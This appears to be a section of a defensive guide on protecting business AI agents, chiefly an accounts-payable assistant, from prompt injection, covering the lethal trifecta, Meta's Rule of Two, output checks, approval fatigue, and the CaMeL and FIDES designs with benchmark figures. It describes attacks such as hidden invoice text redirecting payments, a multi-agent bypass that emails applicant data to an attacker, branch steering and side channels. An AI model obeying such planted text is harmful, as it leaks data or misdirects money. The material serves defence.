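Two tool calls that are harmless separately can leak data together. For example, an assistant that can both read vendor records and reply to suppliers may send one supplier's prices to another. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out.

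Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, and thinks the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three capabilities. He thinks external communication is usually the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. OpenAI does this in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound network requests but doesn't stop an injection from making an answer wrong.

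Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from data theft to harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If it needs all three, it should be supervised, either through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The third property includes making changes, which matters for accounts payable because a payment to a fraudster needn't leak any data.

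The accounts-payable assistant has all three properties. Bowley's *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* lists invoices among the private data and supplier documents among the untrusted inputs that put such agents at risk. The company can't restrict the assistant to trusted authors, since its job is to process outsiders' invoices, and can't cut off its access to vendor data, since it needs that data for payments. So the company has to control the assistant's actions instead, by having the clerk approve payments and allowing only the fixed message to suppliers.

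Other business agents fit the rule more easily. A contract assistant that only displays plain-text summaries to a lawyer reads outside text and private files, but it can't change or send anything. It may still produce a misleading summary, which Meta treats as a less serious outcome that the rule doesn't address. An agent that assigns new sales leads to regions can also comply if it has no access to customer accounts, but an injection could make it misassign every lead. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that combining untrusted input with the power to change things is unsafe even without private data. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the practice of giving each component only the access it needs.

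A refund agent has all three properties because it reads customers' messages, opens their orders and sends money. A company could still run one under the exception for validated actions. A policy engine could allow refunds only to the original card and only up to the price paid, and send larger or unusual cases to a person. Sophos argues in its article that the capabilities people most want tend to give agents all three properties, and that pilot projects fail when companies constrain agents too tightly. Many useful agents can't give up any of the properties, so they will rely on validation.

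Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The accounts-payable assistant could lose access to free-form email once it has read an invoice. A gateway can enforce this with a simple record of what the agent has read during the session, whereas tracking each piece of data through a program, as CaMeL does, requires a redesign.

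Fixed rules can contain mistakes too. Anthropic let Claude's chat application open only web addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had used that exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception.

### Checking replies for known secrets

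Ordinary code can also check replies before anyone receives them. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared nine defence configurations. They put three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched off the model's safety filters. An automated attacker then sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, revising them based on the replies. The output check blocked any reply that contained text from the system prompt.

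The researchers scored leaks from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret. The table lists when each defence first allowed a score of at least 0.9.

| Defence | Rounds before a severe leak |
|---|---|
| Filtering of incoming messages | 39 |
| Security instructions in the prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security instructions before and after the user's text | 277 |
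| Output check, alone or with all the others | None in 500 |

The output check let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks. The paper gives this figure as the total for six runs of 5,000, three with the check alone and three with every defence combined. Those runs add up to 30,000 attacks, so the figure is presumably for each configuration.

The perfect score is less impressive than it appears, because the researchers detected leaks much as the check blocked them, by searching for exact text. They acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret could have passed the check and gone uncounted. They don't report how often the check blocked legitimate output. When they removed the output check from the combined defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.1, too low for even one complete secret to have leaked. That was a single run, but it suggests that layers of weaker defences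 can do better than the paper's headline implies.

Six of the seven researchers work for Swept AI, which sells testing tools that the paper recommends by name. The seventh is at the University of Michigan. Their task was also unusually well suited to a fixed check, because the defender knew the exact text of every secret. The accounts department knows every supplier's account number, so it can block a reply that contains any account number except the recipient's own, but it can't list every sentence that would reveal a competitor's prices. The fixed message in rule 6 is safer for supplier emails because it leaves no room for other text.

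The study didn't test indirect injection, and checking a model's replies wouldn't stop a bad payment. It does recommend keeping secrets out of prompts wherever possible, since a model can't reveal a password it never received. This takes little effort and applies widely.

### Agents that share one account

Retrieval-time permissions work only if the database can identify who made the request. An agent often connects through a service account, a login for software rather than a person, so every query has the same rights. According to AWS, an agent's role on its agent platform applies to everything the agent does. Developers can narrow the rights for one request by adding code that obtains temporary credentials. The application has to choose those credentials based on the clerk's identity, because an injection could influence the model's choice.

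An older finance system may accept only the service account. The application must then filter the results itself, and an error in that filter could expose every vendor record. Overnight jobs run without a user, so there are no user permissions to apply. For these jobs, the company can follow AWS's advice to give each agent its own identity with temporary, limited credentials.

Checking a person's permissions offers little protection if they are too broad. In *AI Beyond Prompts*, a SANS webcast, Williams (2026) warns that agents often have the same standing privileges as the people they assist. New agents can also start with too much access. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AWS's starter toolkit created roles with broad privileges across a customer's account. Only 21% of executives reported complete visibility into what their agents could access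 or did, according to a briefing covered in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*.

The company can spend a month or two logging which permissions an agent uses, then remove the rest. Before removing any, it should check the list of unused permissions with the accounts department, since the logs may not cover tasks that occur only at the end of the financial year.

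### Writing rules for hundreds of tools

WorkOS describes argument checks as unglamorous work, because someone has to write them for every tool, one argument at a time. An agent with 200 tools that take five arguments each has 1,000 arguments to consider. The accounts-payable assistant needs only about five tools, which read mail, read vendor records, read purchase orders, propose payments and send replies. Disconnecting the rest takes far less time than writing rules for them.

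NHIMG, an industry group focused on software and agent identities, notes that default-deny is harder to maintain when several departments' agents use the same tool server. Purchasing may need a query every day that accounts payable should never make, so the rules have to distinguish between agents. NHIMG also warns that strict default-deny can halt legitimate work, and that some older systems can't inspect a tool's arguments. In that case, the company could put a narrower tool, which accepts only a supplier and an invoice number, in front of the old one.

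The company can test its rules on past invoices, then run them on live traffic for several weeks without blocking anything, as Uber does with its guard. If the rules would have refused 40 genuine payments, staff can investigate before any supplier goes unpaid. Suppliers and tools keep changing, so someone in finance has to be responsible for the rules after launch. A software developer may not know, for example, that a supplier legitimately bills above the order value.

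### When people approve too much

A person who approves dozens of routine requests may stop examining them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a study that measured this in 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, according to Willison. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, would have blocked 89% of these commands.

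Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and paid testers may care less about the result than a clerk who handles the company's money. Even so, the human score is low enough to cast doubt on any plan that depends on frequent approvals. Adding a second reviewer might not help much, because two people who each independently caught 13.6% of bad requests would together catch only about 25%.

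This evidence conflicts somewhat with the SANS and AWS advice to send every high-impact action to a person. Auto mode can't fully replace human review, because it misses 11% of the dangerous commands and is a model that an attacker can try to deceive. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent models running in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he trusts that result.

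For payments, companies should let fixed rules handle routine checks and ask people only for judgments they can make with independent information. The approval screen should take the account number and order total directly from the company's records, not from the model's summary. A phone call to the supplier is more useful than a second look at the same screen, because an injection in the invoice can't change what the supplier says.

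Each approval also delays the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that human review of coding agents becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. If the accounts department makes 2,000 payments a month, a two-minute second approval for every payment would take about 67 hours. Requiring one for only 5% of payments would reduce the total to about 17 hours, even if each took ten minutes including the phone call. Those 100 payments may still wait a day for someone to answer the phone, so the department should start the calls well before the invoices are due.

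## CaMeL and the cost of redesigning the agent

A policy engine can block a fraudulent payment, but the model that proposes payments still reads the fraudster's text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind that keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. A company can use CaMeL with models behind a closed API, but it has to replace its agent's central loop.

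### Two models and an interpreter

An ordinary agent uses one model, which reads the result of each tool call before it chooses the next. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing this work between two models. In his dual-model pattern, a privileged model (the planner) chooses the tool calls but sees only trusted text, while a quarantined model (the extractor) reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL turns the pattern into a working system:

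1. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls. It stores the results in variables whose contents the planner never sees.
3. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, the interpreter has the extractor return it in a fixed format, such as a number or a date.
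4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

The labels are necessary because separating the models protects only the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker may still manipulate the data passed to a correctly chosen tool call.

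### A hidden instruction in an invoice

Suppose the clerk asks the accounts-payable assistant to propose payments for all new invoices. The planner might write a program like this:

```
for invoice in read_new_invoices():
    details = extract(invoice, ["supplier number", "invoice number", "amount"])
    vendor = find_vendor(details["supplier number"])
    propose_payment(vendor.account, details["amount"], details["invoice number"])
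```

The printing firm's invoice for £4,200 contains hidden text that tells the assistant to pay a different account and to email the vendor list to a stranger. The planner writes the program before the interpreter opens the invoice, so the planner never reads this text. The program has no line that sends email, so the vendor list is not sent. The extractor reads the hidden text and may try to follow it, but it can only fill in three fields, and none of them is an account number. The interpreter takes the account from the vendor record and proposes a payment to the printing firm.

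A less careful planner might have taken the account number from the invoice. The extractor could then return the attacker's number, and separating the two models would not help. But the number's label would still show that it came from the invoice, so a policy that accepts account numbers only from the vendor record would block the payment. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an injection alters a recipient's address and CaMeL's labels block the resulting data flow.

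Writing that policy takes some care. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules forbids a transfer if untrusted data has affected the recipient or the amount. Paying any honest invoice would break this rule, since the supplier states the amount. Under their rules, a value is also only as trusted as the least trusted thing it depends on. Even the account number from the vendor record could therefore fail, because the program found that record using a supplier number from the invoice.

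The company therefore has to write exceptions, which security researchers call endorsements. It could accept any account number in the vendor record, and any invoice amount that fits the purchase order and has the clerk's approval. An attacker could still make the extractor return a different supplier's number, but the money would go to that supplier's real account.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL confines the agent to the program that the planner wrote from trusted information. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs but cannot add a new one. CaMeL also enforces the company's policies on every tool call. Neither protection depends on recognising an injection, so an attacker cannot add a tool call to the program by rewording the hidden text.

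The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The user's request is trustworthy. A clerk who pastes a supplier's email into the request puts it directly in front of the planner.
- The labels are correct, including those on vendor-record fields that suppliers can edit.
- The policies say what the company means. CaMeL will happily pay an account number from an invoice if no policy forbids it.
- The interpreter works as designed. Nobody has to trust a model here, but a bug in the interpreter could break the guarantee.
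- One agent does the whole job.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that an attack can succeed when several agents share the work, even if CaMeL protects each one. They connected an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The orchestrator and database agent followed their programs as intended. But the orchestrator copied the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treats requests as trusted. That planner added a line that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers had set no policies on the data, and a rule against sending it to unknown recipients might have stopped the email.

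Their repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels, so the receiving planner reads only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between the last two rates suggests that standard attacks seldom exploit the weakness, though an attacker who knew the design could target it. An accounts department that uses one agent to read invoices and another to pay them would need this kind of repair.

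### What an attacker can still do

An attacker can still put false values in permitted fields. The hidden text could make the extractor return £5,000, the full value of the purchase order, instead of £4,200. CaMeL would pass this payment on to the clerk, as the policy engine did with the inflated payment.

An attacker can also influence which branch of the program runs. Suppose the planner writes a program that sends disputed invoices to a manager and all others to the clerk. An injection that makes the extractor answer "not disputed" keeps the invoice away from the manager without adding any step to the program. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They demonstrated it on agents that operate a web browser through the screen. The program had a branch for closing cookie notices, so a fake notice inside an advertisement led the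 agent to click it and go to the attacker's site.

Policies are harder to write for such agents because the same click could log in, delete a file or open a malicious page, whereas a tool called "propose payment" does one thing. CaMeL therefore suits the accounts-payable assistant, which needs only a few single-purpose tools.

The assistant's answer can mislead the clerk too. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a PDF containing an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. If the assistant repeats the instruction in its summary, an employee may obey it, and no policy applies because there is no tool call. An injection could also make the extractor leave something out of the summary, such as a warning that the invoice replaces an earlier one.

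Side channels leak information through the agent's behaviour instead of through the data it sends. Tallam and Miller describe three kinds. If a program fetches a page from a supplier's website once for each overdue invoice, the supplier can count the visits in its server log and learn how many invoices are overdue. If an error stops the program whenever a balance is too low, someone who notices that the next request never came can infer this. And if a step takes longer for some confidential values than for others, someone who measures the delay may work out the value. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting loops like the one over invoices, handling errors and successes the same way, and making sensitive steps take constant time. For most accounts departments, these leaks probably matter less than an inflated invoice.

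### Task completion and cost on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. It has 97 tasks, which testers combine with planted instructions to make 629 attack cases. Undefended agents running on GPT-4o complete a little over 80% of the tasks when there is no attack.

The 67% completion rate that Tallam and Miller quote for CaMeL is out of date. It comes from an early version of the CaMeL paper, which Debenedetti and colleagues have since revised. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of agents without it, but two rival teams that ran CaMeL got much lower results.

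*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (29.9%). The SecureClaw system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. CaMeL's completion rate under attack was 31.0%, so the attacks made almost no difference. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks (37.5%) with its policies switched on. Randori, the system that paper proposes, completed about twice as many, as did CaMeL with its policies switched off. Most of the loss in that test therefore came from strict policies rather than planning in advance.

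Both teams had a reason to want their own system to look better, and SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the comparison. Some of the lost tasks were also unsafe. *The LLMbda Calculus* cites another system whose policies cut its completed Slack tasks from 15 of 21 to 8. That system's developers observed that many tasks require data flows that no secure policy would allow. A company can recover some of these tasks with endorsements, as Randori does, but each endorsement gives untrusted data a little more influence.

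The running cost depends on how many times the system calls a model. As a rule of thumb, Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of calls. The original accounts-payable assistant calls its model three times per invoice, or 60 times for 20 invoices. The program above needs 21 calls, one for planning and 20 for extraction. Each extraction call also sends only one invoice, while an ordinary agent often resends everything it has read so far. But the planner's prompt has to explain every tool and the restricted language, and a faulty program requires another attempt.

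More complicated work needs much longer programs. The programs Foerster and colleagues examined averaged about 52 lines and 5 tool calls for AgentDojo tasks, and about 213 lines and 41 tool calls for tasks on a computer screen. The screen tasks needed longer programs because the planner had to prepare for many situations that never arose. Even with these longer programs, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest ordinary agents.

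### When the next step depends on a document

Some tasks cannot be planned in advance because the steps depend on what is in the documents. All 60 tasks in Li and colleagues' AgentDyn tests were of this kind. The table shows the share of tasks completed with each defence in place when there was no attack.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
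| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL either, but that means little because the agent never finished a task. Progent adjusts permissions while the agent works, and DRIFT can revise its initial plan. Agents using DRIFT completed over half of the tasks that the undefended agents completed, with attack success rates of 0.8% to 3.1% on these three models. Li and colleagues had also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation. A company can instead let the agent pass a task to an employee when its program can't continue.

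How common such tasks are depends on the definition. Li and colleagues count 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) counts about 20, because it includes every task in which the right tool calls depend on the data. CaMeL can handle some of these by putting a conditional in the plan. If the user asks for a calendar entry whenever an email requests a meeting, the planner can write both branches in advance. It can't write the branches in advance if the user asks the agent to carry out whatever an email requests, because the email could request anything.

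In accounts payable, the plan can include a step that sends any invoice without a purchase order to a clerk. It probably won't cover the case where the printing firm delivered the job in two parts and put the second delivery note on a new website. An ordinary agent might find the note and finish the task, but attackers exploit that same flexibility.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that general-purpose agents must be able to replan, since even a harmless error such as a retired API can break a fixed program. They accept that outside text will then influence the plan, and propose that a model judge each proposed change from a structured description, without seeing the text that prompted it. Theirs is a position paper with no test results. *Kaer* (2026) offers a benchmark of 14 tasks that a fixed plan can complete only if it already contains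 the agents and steps needed to get past an obstacle.

Training the model avoids the problem. *SecPO* (2026) reports that a retrained open model completed 43 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks, as many as the same model without the defence. A company that uses a closed API can't train its model this way. Unlike CaMeL, training also offers no guarantee about which tools an injection can trigger.

### FIDES and restricted answers

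In FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, the planner produces one action at a time instead of a complete program, so it can react to what the agent finds. When a tool returns text that is less trusted than anything the planner has read so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Trusted fields stay visible. In one banking task, the agent judged a transaction suspicious from its trusted amount and date, without reading its untrusted description.

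If the planner needs to know something about hidden text, it can have an isolated model answer yes or no, or choose from a short list. For each document, for example, it could ask whether the text is an invoice, a credit note or a complaint, and then decide what to do. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and a choice among eight options carries three, which is too little to hold an instruction. The policies can therefore accept these answers as a basis for action and reject free text, which has no such limit. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, as in branch steering.

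FIDES tracks confidentiality with sets of permitted readers. If a value combines data from two sources, only people who may read both sources may read the result. Suppose the accounts team and the printing firm may read the printing firm's prices, and the accounts team and a paper mill may read the paper mill's prices:

{accounts, printer} ∩ {accounts, mill} = {accounts}

A comparison of the two price lists may then go to the accounts team but to neither supplier. FIDES would block an email sending it to the printing firm, even if an injection had led the agent to attempt it. This protection covers only data that the agent sends directly. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES, like CaMeL, doesn't stop someone from drawing conclusions from the order of the agent's tool calls. A rule strict enough to stop that would forbid nearly all outgoing messages once the agent had read anything confidential.

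FIDES was tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows tasks completed when there was no attack. The middle column is for an ordinary agent that has the same policies but can't hide text in variables.

| Environment | No defence | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
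| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent and none against either agent with policies. Their claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks compares its average of about 50% with about 42% for the ordinary agent with policies. The undefended agent averages about 84%, which is 34 percentage points higher than FIDES. On o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew to 16 points. Current models would probably do better still, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the performance loss from multi-CaMeL also shrinks as models become more capable.

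Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of this test because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well FIDES handles tasks whose steps depend on a document. Restricted answers couldn't help with some of those tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES by design blocks most of the resulting actions. A company that wants an agent to obey outside documents has to decide whose documents to trust, whatever architecture it uses.

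### Proposals for using CaMeL in a business

Tallam and Miller, who work for the security company SentinelAI, propose changes to make CaMeL more practical for large companies, but they publish no experiments.

| Proposal | What it would do | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Input screening | Check the user's request for bad links and suspicious phrases | Takes under 5 milliseconds in unpublished internal tests |
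| Output audit | Scan each answer for planted instructions and links | Over 90% accuracy of language models on a general test |
| Three risk tiers | Match the strictness of checks to the harm an action could do | Over 90% of legitimate work continues, citing a NIST guide |
| Cached plans and simple parsers | Reuse known programs and read structured data without a model | Up to 50% fewer tokens and less delay in unpublished internal tests |
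| Batched extraction | Extract values from many documents in one call | None |
| Central policies | Keep all tool rules in one system, such as Open Policy Agent | None |

Several references do not support the claims attached to them. The guide from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a method of access control and advises on its use, so it is an odd source for a result about preserved workflows and blocked attacks. MNLI, the general language test, checks whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, which is a different task from detecting a planted instruction. The reference for CaMeL lists a different paper, about poisoning a model's training data. The speed claims may well be true, but without a description of the tests, a company can't tell whether they apply to its work.

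The proposals can still be useful as design ideas. Input screening addresses a gap in CaMeL, which treats the user's request as trusted even though clerks paste supplier emails into it. But screening is an ordinary filter and will miss some attacks. A separate box for pasted text would close the gap more reliably, if the application labeled that text as untrusted and sent it only to the extractor.

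The green tier covers reading open data, yellow covers changes within the user's own workspace, and red covers anything irreversible or visible outside the company. Yellow actions need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data, and red ones need full checks and multi-factor approval. All payments would be red, so the clerk would face the same approval fatigue as users of coding agents unless fixed rules did most of the checking. Reading a confidential vendor record fits none of the tiers well, because it changes nothing but isn't open data. CaMeL already lets a company write a separate policy for each tool, so the tiers are mainly a guide to how strict each policy should be.

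Batched extraction could weaken CaMeL. Tallam and Miller suggest putting 100 receipts into one prompt to save money. A malicious receipt could then change the amounts that the extractor returns for the other 99. The company can avoid this by using a separate extraction call for each supplier's documents. The calls don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time.

Cached plans look like the most promising idea for accounts payable, because the clerk makes the same few requests every week. A developer can review the program for each request once and store it. The company then hardly needs a planner, since it could write the four-line program by hand, use a model only to extract values, and get the same protection against added steps. Unusual requests would go to a person or to a separate assistant that can't make payments.

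### What developers would have to rebuild

CaMeL needs no access to a model's weights or hidden states, because the protection comes from the interpreter. The planner and the extractor can both run through the same API, and Peters-Gill and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for both roles. A company could also use an expensive model as the planner and a cheaper one as the extractor.

However, the rest of the agent has to change. Developers must replace the loop in which the model reads a result and chooses the next step. They must document the format of every tool's output, because the planner has to write code for results it will never see. Each data source needs labels, and each tool needs a policy. For their FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues wrapped AgentDojo's tools in code that adds labels and adjusted the planner's instructions by hand. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) makes the same point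 about a related design, in which unprivileged agents turn risky text into structured data for privileged ones. Developers have to build the split into each application, so a platform can't just switch it on.

A company can't add CaMeL by redirecting its traffic through a gateway, and a customer of Copilot or Agentforce can't add it at all. The best time to adopt it is probably when building a new agent or giving an existing one the power to move money.

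The redesign also changes what the company must test when the provider replaces a model, because a new planner may write different programs for the same request. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks each program before it runs against rules about the order of steps. For accounts payable, one rule could require the second approver's phone call before any payment above £10,000. If a program breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends the planner a sequence of steps that would violate it and prompts it to correct the program. No tool has run by then, so the company has nothing to undo. CaMeLoT simplifies loops by assuming they could repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

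### Products and newer versions in 2026

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), labels now pass through tool calls automatically. According to Microsoft's documentation, the framework also enforces policies before a sensitive tool runs. This removes much of the engineering for companies that already use the framework, but they still have to decide which data to trust and what each tool may do. The release doesn't show how many businesses rely on FIDES.

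Google uses a looser version of the idea in the Chrome browser's agent. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews the main model's proposed actions. Google says the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired it. The critic receives only a description of each action, according to Google Cloud, which offers the same protection to businesses. The main model still reads web pages before it decides what to do, so an injection can influence its plan, and the critic must then detect any bad action that results. Chrome's agent can handle unexpected pages, but it does not have CaMeL's guarantee.

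*SPA* (2026) extends the design to agents that keep working across many requests, combining advance planning with information-flow control. An accounts-payable assistant that remembers last month's correspondence would need a similar defense, because a sentence from an old supplier email could otherwise reach the planner weeks later as part of the assistant's own notes.
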